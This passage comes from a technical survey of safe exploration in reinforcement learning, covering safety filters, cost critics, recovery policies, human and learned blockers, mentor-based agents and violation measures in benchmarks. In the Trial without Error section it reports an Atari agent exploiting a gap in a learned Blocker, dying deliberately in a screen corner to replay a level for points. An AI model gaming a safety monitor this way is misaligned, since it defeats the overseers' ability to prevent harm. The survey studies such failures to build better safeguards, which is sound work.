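Markgraf and colleagues prove that both options have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the two options also produce identical updates. With deterministic policies, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, because the filter's derivative contains an exact zero. A critic trained on proposed actions has small errors that keep it from being perfectly flat, and these can give the policy a slope to follow.

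Filtering also reduces the variety of the data. Suppose a policy explores by drawing its speed from a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About 98% of its proposals are above 1, and the filter lowers them all to exactly 1. A reward for randomness in the proposals would then mostly reward variety that never reaches the motors.

Novelty bonuses have a similar problem. If the agent counts proposed actions, it can collect a bonus for proposing 3, then 4, then 5, even when the safety layer corrects all three to the same action. The designer can avoid this by calculating the bonus from the executed action. As with shields, the agent's model of the world also has to learn from the executed action.

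The usual remedy for flat gradients is a penalty on the distance between the two actions:

w‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²

If the policy proposes a speed of 3 and the filter executes 1, the penalty is 4w, and it falls as the proposal moves back towards 1. When the filter is part of the environment, designers subtract this penalty from the reward. When the filter is part of the policy, subtracting the penalty isn't enough, because the gradient of the reward still has to pass through the filter. The penalty has to act on the proposal directly, either as an extra term in the policy's training objective or through a second critic that predicts future penalties. With these changes, Markgraf and colleagues found that a filter inside the policy could match or beat one in the environment.

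Kushwaha and Biron's method combines the two options. It trains the critic on executed actions but uses it to rate the policy's unfiltered proposals. The critic has no data on proposals that the filter always changes, so its ratings of them are extrapolated. Only the penalty for unsafe proposals keeps the policy from learning to propose actions that the critic overrates.

### When a policy depends on its filter

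As with a shield, a policy trained behind a filter may not learn to act safely without it. Yang and colleagues tested this in CBF-RL with a simulated robot crossing an area with obstacles. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, or with neither. The safety term penalises a proposed action for breaking the barrier condition and for its distance from the filtered action. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts and recorded how often it reached the goal.

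| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety term only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter did very well with the filter on, but with it off, it did worse than the policy trained with no protection, which had learned from its collisions. The safety term prevented most of this dependence on the filter. Training with both the filter and the safety term, rather than the safety term alone, raised success in tests without a filter by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap grew to about 4 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training and testing. The filter mainly helped during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

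Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both components. Without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, while a policy trained without the barrier components tripped on those stairs. The team prefers to remove the filter because noisy sensors make it unreliable on real hardware. In the navigation test, however, removing it raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. This result supports leaving the filter on where a reliable one is available, as did the experiments with shields in Snake.

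### Does a filter limit the final reward?

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter need not reduce the reward an agent eventually earns. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. It also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the agent can't do better by proposing something unsafe. An agent that learns the best policy with the filter on therefore earns as much as the best policy that never breaks the safety limit.

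The proof has several conditions:

- The filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever.
- Every episode starts inside that region.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays on after training.

The barrier in the wall example doesn't meet the first condition. A speed of 1.9 would take the robot from 0.8 to 0.99, where it could still stop, but the halving rule forbids that speed. The robot instead needs five steps to reach 0.99, so it loses reward if time matters. With a margin of 0.05, the filter keeps the robot from going past 0.9, so it can't collect any reward there until σ falls. A filter that relaxes as data arrive also breaks the condition that nothing changes over time.

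An exploration bonus that fades also violates that condition, but this affects only the claims about reward. The safety claim holds for any sequence of policies, so a perfect filter keeps even the most curious agent safe from the first step onward. The proof also doesn't cover how long learning takes. It assumes an algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment, and flat gradients can prevent a practical algorithm from doing so.

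Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, with five runs per task. The first used simulation to check whether a backup policy, trained beforehand in a simulator, could still stop the car safely after each action, much as Goodall's shield does. With this filter, the agent had no safety violations during training. The second used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. With it, the agent had some violations, but fewer than an unfiltered agent or one with a limit on expected cost. With either filter, final rewards were at least as high as without one. When the car had to drive fast around a circle inside four walls, the first filter also sped up learning because the agent wasted less time on crashes.

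### Letting the agent move away from danger

A barrier filter limits only movement towards the wall, so the robot at 0.8 may back away at any speed. Some safety layers also limit movement away from the wall. ATACOM, a method for robot arms and drones, converts each action into movement along the safety limits and shrinks the part at right angles to them. Near a limit, it shrinks movement in both directions, so a robot close to the wall can slide along it but has difficulty leaving. This is a particular problem for exploration because the agent keeps collecting data from the same strip beside the wall.

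Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by checking the direction of each action. Their version first cancels any drift that would carry the robot towards a limit if it took no action. It then calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit, and ignores the limits the robot would move away from. In a corner, a robot driving away from one wall and towards another is restricted only by the wall ahead. The change keeps ATACOM's safety guarantee if the model of the robot and its limits is perfect.

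Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on a simulated drone and simulated robot arms playing air hockey, with 15 runs each. The directional version learned faster in every task and usually reached better final performance. It had slightly more violations in the first rounds of training, because the agent could move more freely, but generally fewer or about the same number over the whole of training. The researchers attribute small violations in air hockey to faster movement combined with an inaccurate model, which leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

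The results were less consistent when the agent had to learn the limits from data. Directional constraints sped up learning when the agent controlled the arm's speed, but had no clear effect when it controlled the arm's acceleration. In the speed-controlled task, the researchers also tried a version that learned the limits directly, with a fixed safety threshold and no unrestricted warm-up phase. It learned faster and more safely than the others, and the researchers attribute most of the safety gain to the shorter period of unrestricted exploration.

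## How can an agent learn what is unsafe before it does harm?

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and ActSafe's camera-based agents both needed an initial period of unprotected exploration. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, note that an agent whose only safety information is a failure signal has to fail a few times during training. To avoid even those failures, the agent needs knowledge from outside the training run, such as records of earlier accidents or the judgement of a human observer.

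### The "curiosity killed the cat" theorem

Some agents do not stop at a few failures. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer program could describe, the expected future reward of such an agent approaches the best achievable from its current position. Because the standard depends on the agent's current position, an agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as is possible there.

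Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent that becomes optimal in every computable world repeats every computable course of action infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose a robot has driven off a kerb ten times and gained nothing. Its experience also fits a computable world in which the eleventh drive off the kerb brings the highest possible reward forever. If the robot never drives off the kerb again, it won't be optimal in that world, so it must try an eleventh time. The same argument then applies to the twelfth.

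If each attempt destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000, and it falls towards zero. The agent therefore either destroys itself or at some point loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a machine that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act. The theorem also holds for any other event.

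The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. It also applies only to agents that start out treating every computable environment as possible. An exploration bonus alone doesn't put an agent in this class. The proof doesn't cover DOPE and ActSafe because their designers rule out most environments beforehand by supplying a safe policy and assumptions about how the environment can behave.

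### Giving up the guarantee

An agent can instead weigh each experiment against its risks and accept that it may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 on every step after that, and the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount of 0.9 per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, any further try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, although the second action could give twice the reward of the first.

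Caution of this kind is only as good as the agent's initial beliefs. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or an existing program. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's behaviour by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and the agent's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

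Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

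Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it chooses its own actions, it pursues reward based on its current beliefs, and a wrong generalisation could still lead it into a trap.

### Learning a cost critic from past failures

A cost critic, the learned predictor of an action's future cost, can get its first data from failures that did little harm. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot or records of past accidents. Their method, SQRL, trains a critic Q that estimates the probability of a future failure. Q is 1 in a failed state, and elsewhere

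Q(s, a) = γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where γ is a discount and a′ is the next action. A failure that is certain to come k steps later therefore gets an estimate of γᵏ.

In the first phase, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the limit, because these reveal the most about where the boundary lies. In the second phase, it learns a new task, and the critic discards any proposed action whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. If every proposed action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the least risky one. A multiplier also makes the policy less likely to propose risky actions.

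The critic's predictions depend on an assumption about how the agent will behave next. If a careful turn comes from an early, random policy that crashes soon afterwards, the critic learns that careful turns lead to crashes. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on behaviour that the critic has already filtered.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. On a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. When a robot hand had to turn a cube further than in practice, it dropped the cube least often with the critic, but an unconstrained agent eventually did the task better because the critic could be too cautious.

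Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk limit if the critic is accurate and the first-phase data cover all the states and actions the agent encounters later. But a novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states and trying actions that those data don't cover.

### A second policy that takes over

A critic that discards actions still depends on the task policy to propose a safe one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate recovery policy, trained only to lower the estimated risk. At every step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic estimates that the action's risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

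The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded failures, which don't need to show anyone doing the task. For the navigation tasks, these recordings came from starting the agent at random places and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task of lifting one block out of a group without toppling the others, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, of which 363 broke the safety rule. As few as 1,000 steps were enough for good results on that task. Skipping this early training worsened results much more than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards, so most of the benefit came from what the agent learned before it began the task.

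Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on a real surgical robot it was about 3 times. Four of the five competing constrained methods used the same critic and recorded data, so Recovery RL's advantage over those four seems to come from keeping the task and safety policies separate. The ratio can be high despite many violations if successes are also frequent, but separate counts show that Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every simulated task.

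In the remaining failures, either the critic missed the danger or it flagged the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. The table compares these two kinds of failure. "Steps of warning" is how far ahead the critic could flag an inevitable failure, calculated from γ and the threshold. In the block task, for example, γ was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35. Since 0.85⁶ is 0.38 and 0.85⁷ is 0.32, a perfect critic would flag an inevitable failure at most six steps ahead.

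| Task | Steps of warning | Violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 5 | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 6 | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 8 | 27% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 5 | 0% |

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to alert a person when recovery is hard to learn. This might have prevented many of the failures in the first block task, though some warnings may have come too late for anyone to act on. It would have prevented none on the surgical robot, because the critic missed the danger every time. The moving-arm task allowed the most warning time in principle, but the critic missed a high share of dangers, so errors in its estimates were probably a bigger problem there than how far ahead it predicted.

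### Where the critic has no data

A critic's errors matter most when the agent's search tends to find them. A bonus for unfamiliar actions has this effect because it fills the list of proposals with the actions the critic has the least data on. If an agent proposes 100 unfamiliar, dangerous actions, and the critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance that it passes at least one is 99.4%.

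Bharadhwaj and colleagues respond by making the critic overestimate risk where data are thin. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics, needs no recorded failures. While training the critic, it lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions that the current policy proposes. If the critic could fit each action separately, each estimate would settle at

Q = target + α(π/D − 1)

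where the target is the ordinary estimate, π is the policy's probability of proposing the action, D is the action's share of the data in that state, and α sets the strength of the effect. Let α be 0.01. If a bonus makes the policy propose an action half the time and that action makes up 2% of the data, its estimated risk rises by 0.24. If a stronger bonus makes the policy propose it 90% of the time, the increase is 0.44. The surcharge therefore grows with curiosity. The familiar alternative, with 98% of the data, gets an estimate slightly below its target, so the method overestimates risk on average but not for every action.

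The extra 0.24 disappears only as the agent carries out the action and the data come to match the proposals. If it puts the action above the limit, the agent doesn't carry out the action, so D stays at 2% and the extra 0.24 remains. This can keep a safe but unfamiliar corridor closed, as happened with safe routes under Brorholt and colleagues' robust shield.

The limit on each action also tightens after failures. The threshold is

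(1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and V = 1%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. Once V reaches 3%, the threshold is zero, and the agent simply takes the action with the lowest estimate among 100 candidates. The algorithm also starts training this way, because it initially sets V equal to χ. In the first episodes the agent is therefore as cautious as it can be, but its critic hasn't learned anything yet, so the lowest estimate means little.

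Bharadhwaj and colleagues also keep each new policy close to the previous one and prove an upper bound on its probability of failure. The bound is χ plus some error terms, minus a term for the critic's overestimation. One error term is

√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of each update and ε_C is the largest change in expected risk that the new policy causes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400 times ε_C. The bound therefore says little unless updates are tiny or the critic overestimates risk substantially.

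In simulated tasks with robot arms, a car and a four-legged walker, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and similar or better task reward. Some of those methods also ended with almost no failures per episode, but this one reached that level much earlier. Quite a few failures still occurred when χ was zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the critic early in training. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. The walker began training with a policy that already let it stand.

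Another response is to stop an exploratory run before it reaches unfamiliar danger. Leave No Trace, a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting position, and switches to that policy when a safe return looks doubtful. The agent then gives up anything it can't undo, including harmless one-way trips, such as dropping through a hatch into a room with another exit. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full return often impractical, so their recovery policy only goes back to the nearest region that looks safe. This allows more exploration, but the agent can drift far from its starting point as long as the critic rates each step as safe.

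None of these critic experiments used a novelty bonus. A curious agent would probably meet the critic's errors more often than the results suggest.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can supply the missing knowledge during training. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had someone watch an agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every action that would cause a catastrophe. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the rest of training. They set its threshold low so that it would miss fewer dangerous actions, even if it blocked more safe ones.

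In Pong, a catastrophe was defined as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. The supervised agents learned both games without causing a catastrophe, while agents trained without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

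An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker eventually failed to prevent deaths. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. The Blocker stopped this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues think the corner looked too different from the Blocker's training images. The agent found this gap at random and then exploited it for reward. A novelty bonus would have rewarded it for visiting such corners from the start.

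Twenty minutes of correcting mistakes in the training labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20, though a new agent might still find other gaps in the Blocker. In Pong, where the danger was simple, the Blocker stopped every attempt by an agent that had previously learned to seek the catastrophe.

Penalties alone could not replace the Blocker. The Pong agent, when given large penalties but never blocked, kept returning to the forbidden zone at a low rate because of forgetting. Once it rarely entered the zone, it had few recent examples of the penalty to learn from, and its probability of moving there fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%.

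The main obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per decision × decisions per dangerous action × dangerous examples needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of dangerous actions took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per decision and one dangerous action every 166 decisions. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it proposed a dangerous action only about once in 100,000 decisions. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

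A curious agent can need less supervision because it proposes dangerous actions more often. If a curiosity bonus led it to propose one in every 20 decisions, the same calculation would give 32 minutes of supervision. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that explore aggressively while a person is there to stop them. This works only for dangers that the agent can reach early. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that contains a ledge, which would mean at least a year of supervision.

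Blocking also requires a person who recognises danger in time. Saunders and colleagues used games slow enough for a person to interrupt, and only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it. In that case, letting the person act, as Mentee does, is safer than relying on the person to block.

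Recent work tries to automate the whole intervention. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent learns alongside a robot's policy and decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort, which matters most early on, while the intervention agent is still learning. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method in the same line, requests intervention when a situation is novel or risky, whereas an exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching novel situations.

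### Asking before acting

An agent that asks for help needs a person only some of the time, but it must know when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can, in each round, ask a mentor what to do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round, the agent has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 10,000 rounds. To keep that chance at 1%, it must lower the risk per round to about 1 in a million.

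The first result is that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's choice in one situation gives no information about the right choice in another, past answers, however many, can't show the agent how to act safely in a new situation. The second result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. In that case, the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero as the run gets longer.

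*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the rule behind such results. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its current state is close to states in which it has already asked a relevant question, and asks for help otherwise. The designer sets the algorithm's parameters according to the planned length of the run, because even a small constant risk adds up. The rule also requires that similar actions be safe in nearby states. This may not hold for a robot near the top of a staircase, where the right action one centimetre from the edge may differ from the right action at the edge.

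This rule and the distance-based bonus of Aydeniz and colleagues use almost the same measure, which is how far a state is from earlier ones. The bonus draws the agent toward distant states, while the rule makes it more likely to ask the mentor when it reaches them. A curious agent could therefore explore safely under the rule, but it would use up the mentor's time quickly. Questions become rare only if the states become familiar, so an agent that keeps finding new rooms has to keep asking.

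### Feedback on imagined behaviour

A person can also judge behaviour that never takes place. ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate imagined trajectories. A person rates them, and the ratings are used to train a reward model. The algorithm looks for trajectories that have very high or very low predicted reward, that look new, or on which several reward models disagree. This curiosity-driven search happens inside the learned model, so trying something unsafe, such as driving down the stairs, causes no damage.

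Saunders and colleagues had already suggested that an agent could learn about catastrophes without causing any, by building a good model of the world from its experience in safe regions. They compare this to chemists, who know to avoid some substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. But the model may be wrong about regions the agent hasn't visited. If the robot's data contain no stairs, its model may predict level floor beyond the top step, and a person who sees the robot crossing it in the predicted trajectory will rate that trajectory as safe. More ratings won't correct the model. The designer needs data that show what a fall looks like, perhaps from a simulator or recorded accidents.

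### Exploring first where harm is tolerable

An agent can learn how to explore in a controlled setting and then use that skill on the real task. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) first train a guide, called SaGui, with a safety cost and a budget for that cost but no task. The guide may exceed this budget during training because it practises in a laboratory or simulator. On the real task, the guide collects the first data, and a second policy, the student, learns from them.

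The guide's bonus for each step is the expected distance between the current state and the next one. Yang and colleagues intend this to encourage visits to new states, but the formula doesn't take into account where the agent has already been. A robot that shuttles between two points a metre apart gets the same bonus per metre as one that crosses the whole building. Yang and colleagues also reward the guide for random actions, which makes endless shuttling less likely, and they mention the entropy of the visited states as a possible improvement. Yang and Spaan's Constrained Entropy Maximization later used that entropy as its objective.

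The student maximises, apart from a reward for randomness,

r + λ log π_guide(a | s)

where λ is the multiplier on safety cost and π_guide is the guide's probability of taking the same action. An action that the guide would take half the time reduces the student's reward by 0.7λ, and one that it would take 1% of the time by 4.6λ. The pull towards the guide is therefore strongest when the student has been over budget. Like any multiplier, it lags, so the guide's control over early data collection has to prevent the first violations.

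Yang and colleagues propose measuring the benefit of a guide at the start of training. Suppose the cost budget is 25. If an agent learning from scratch starts with a cost of 80 and an agent with a guide starts at 20, which is within the budget, the "safety jump-start" is 80 − 25 = 55. In their experiments, the guide almost completely prevented violations on the real task, and the guided agent learned faster than it did with a guide that explored less well.

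The transfer assumes that whenever two real situations look the same to the guide, each action has the same future cost in both, whatever the agent does afterwards. Moving the goal is consistent with this assumption if the move doesn't affect the danger. The assumption fails on a wet floor if the guide learned only on dry ones and has no sensor for the difference. The guide would then drive on the wet floor at a speed that was safe in the laboratory, and the student would learn to do the same.

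## Do safety limits hold early in training in practice?

Most tests of safe learning methods report the cost of the final policy. This makes methods easy to compare but leaves out what the agent did during training, so a method can look safe even if its training included hundreds of harmful episodes.

### Four measures of violation

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a budget of 25 per episode. These are its average costs in successive blocks of 100 episodes:

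| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 120 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent passes on final cost and fails on three other measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | Average of the last block | 20 | 25 |
| Cost rate | All cost divided by all steps | 0.0447 | 0.025 |
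| Worst episode | Highest cost of any episode | At least 120 | 25 |
| Cumulative overshoot | Sum of all cost above the budget | 21,500 | 0 |

The overshoot here uses block averages, so it treats the episodes in a block as runs of one policy.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym and proposed the cost rate in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a measure that covers everything the agent does in training, not only its behaviour in separate tests. They also preferred to count all cost, including cost within the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk.

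They acknowledge that the cost rate has two weaknesses. First, a long run can average away a bad start. If the agent above trained for another 4,000 episodes at a cost of 20 per episode, its cost rate would fall to 0.0249 and it would pass, although its first 500 episodes would be just as harmful as before. Second, the cost rate hides oscillation, because safe episodes offset unsafe ones, as they do in the weaker guarantees for multipliers. Cumulative overshoot, which is the same as strong violation, doesn't allow this offsetting. Of the four measures, only the worst episode captures a single disaster, but it depends on luck and tends to rise with the number of episodes.

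In Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, two multiplier methods cut the final policy's cost above the limit to about 2% or 3% of an unconstrained agent's. Their cost rate over all of training, which also counts cost within the limit, was about a quarter of that agent's. The difference between these figures doesn't prove that early episodes exceeded the limit. If the limit is 25 and an unconstrained agent incurs a cost of 100 per episode, an agent that incurs exactly 25 in every episode never exceeds the limit but still has a quarter of the unconstrained agent's cost rate. However, Ray and colleagues conclude that agents with neither a model of the world nor a store of past experience can't avoid violations in training, because they need to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

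### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX to compare seven safe learning methods and an unconstrained one. The eight CRAX tasks include steering past hazards, pushing a block, walking under a speed limit and crouching below a low ceiling, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every agent for 500 million steps with a budget of 25 and ran each combination ten times.

The standard multiplier method was the safest by final cost. It ended within the budget in 96% of the 24 task versions, compared with 50% for a fixed penalty and 12% for the unconstrained agent.

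An appendix examines training itself for four of the methods at the easiest level. It divides the average overshoot by the budget:

V = (1/d) × average of max(0, J − d)

where J is the expected cost at each point in training. The agent in the example above would score 0.86. The four methods were the multiplier, its PID version, P3O (which raises a penalty while cost is over the budget) and FOCOPS (which keeps each new policy close to the previous one). On the task of making a humanoid robot walk under a speed limit, they had these results:

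| Method | Over budget during training? | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PID multiplier | Yes, but less | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | Yes, by more than 25 on average | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| FOCOPS | No | 3.1 | 228 |

All four algorithms ended training with costs within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier. FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout, but its low reward shows that it barely learned the task.

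Results varied on the other tasks. All four methods clearly exceeded the budget when the robot had to push a block or drive in a circle inside a boundary. None did in the low-ceiling task or when a walker had to step around hazards, but the unconstrained agent also ended within the budget there, so these tasks are weak tests of the safety methods. The PID version violated the budget less than the standard multiplier in every task where either violated it, which supports Stooke and colleagues' claim that it reduces overshoot.

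CRAX can't show what happened in the very first episodes because the software logs costs only once per million steps, or every 1,000 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. Even an average cost of 1,000 throughout the first million steps would add only 0.08 to V, because those steps make up 0.2% of the run.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) covers a much earlier stage of training, counting violations in the first 10,000 steps of Safety Gym tasks. Its method, which plans with a learned model, had the fewest violations of the model-based methods tested but earned slightly lower reward. Constrained model-free methods had several orders of magnitude more violations.

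### Why cost critics underestimate

Multiplier lag accounts for some of this early harm. Another cause is the cost critic, which tends to predict too little cost.

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12, so each estimate is right on average. An agent trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise. The average estimate for the chosen action is therefore 9, although its true cost is 10. With five such actions, the average falls to about 8.1.

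The critic then learns from its own predictions, so the error spreads to earlier states. If every step adds an error of 1 and the discount is 0.99, the errors can add up to 99.

A curious agent is likely to be more biased, because errors are usually largest for the unfamiliar actions it favours. If the errors in the example were ±6 instead of ±2, the average estimate for the better-looking of two actions would be 7, three times as far from the truth.

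If the critic underestimates cost, the multiplier λ can also rise too late, because some algorithms update λ from the critic's prediction instead of from measured cost. If the true cost is 40, the budget is 25 and the critic predicts 15, λ falls when it should rise.

### A memory of dangerous states

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues compared critics' cost predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The critics of two standard methods, one of them the PID multiplier, consistently underestimated the cost in several tasks.

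Their remedy is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which raises the estimated cost of states that resemble earlier dangers. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and store the states in which it incurred a cost, in compressed form.
2. For each state the agent visited, find the ten most similar states in the memory.
3. Turn each distance l into a similarity, 0.001/(l² + 0.001), which is 1 for an identical state and close to zero for a distant one.
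4. Add up the ten similarities and take the square root. The result, after rescaling, is the intrinsic cost c_I.
5. Train the cost critic on c + w c_I instead of c, where w is an adjustable weight.

Before rescaling, the intrinsic cost is about 3.2 for a state identical to all ten remembered dangers, 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from all of them, and 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1. The cost grows with the number of similar dangerous visits, the reverse of a count-based curiosity bonus of 1/√N, which shrinks as the agent makes more similar visits.

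The weight depends on the critic's latest error ε, which is its estimate minus the cost measured on recent runs:

w ← max(0, γⁿ(w − αε/c_I))

Here α is the learning step and n is the number of updates so far. An underestimate makes ε negative and raises w, while an overestimate lowers w. The factor γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the extra cost disappears over time and the critic can converge to the true cost.

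Gao and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using six runs of 10 million steps each and a cost budget of 25. The method had substantially fewer violations than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. In the running tasks, average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. However, a robot that hasn't learned to run can't break a speed limit, so its first episodes would probably be safe under any method.

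One comparison suggests that it matters where the extra cost is added. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the cost equally everywhere, so it doesn't help the agent identify danger. Another comparison used the higher prediction from two trained cost critics. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it, because the two networks tended to make the same mistakes.

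The memory starts empty, so it gives no protection in the first batch of episodes. Later, it covers only dangers similar to those the agent has already met. The paper also proves that each new policy's cost is at most the budget minus the expected intrinsic cost, plus an error term. That error term has the same form as the one in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound, which was too large to be informative. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data in fields such as driving, where collecting dangerous experience is too costly.

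### Does more exploration cause more violations?

A direct test would train one constrained algorithm with several values of β and record the cost of every early episode. Experiments close to this design are very rare. The nearest is in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), which kept the critics the same and changed how the agent explored.

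Their agents use uncertainty to choose which actions to try, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. The agent trains one policy but collects data with a slightly different one, shifted towards actions with a high optimistic estimate of reward. This estimate is the average of several critics plus a multiple of their disagreement. An earlier method, ORAC, also shifts towards actions with a low optimistic estimate of cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) state in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

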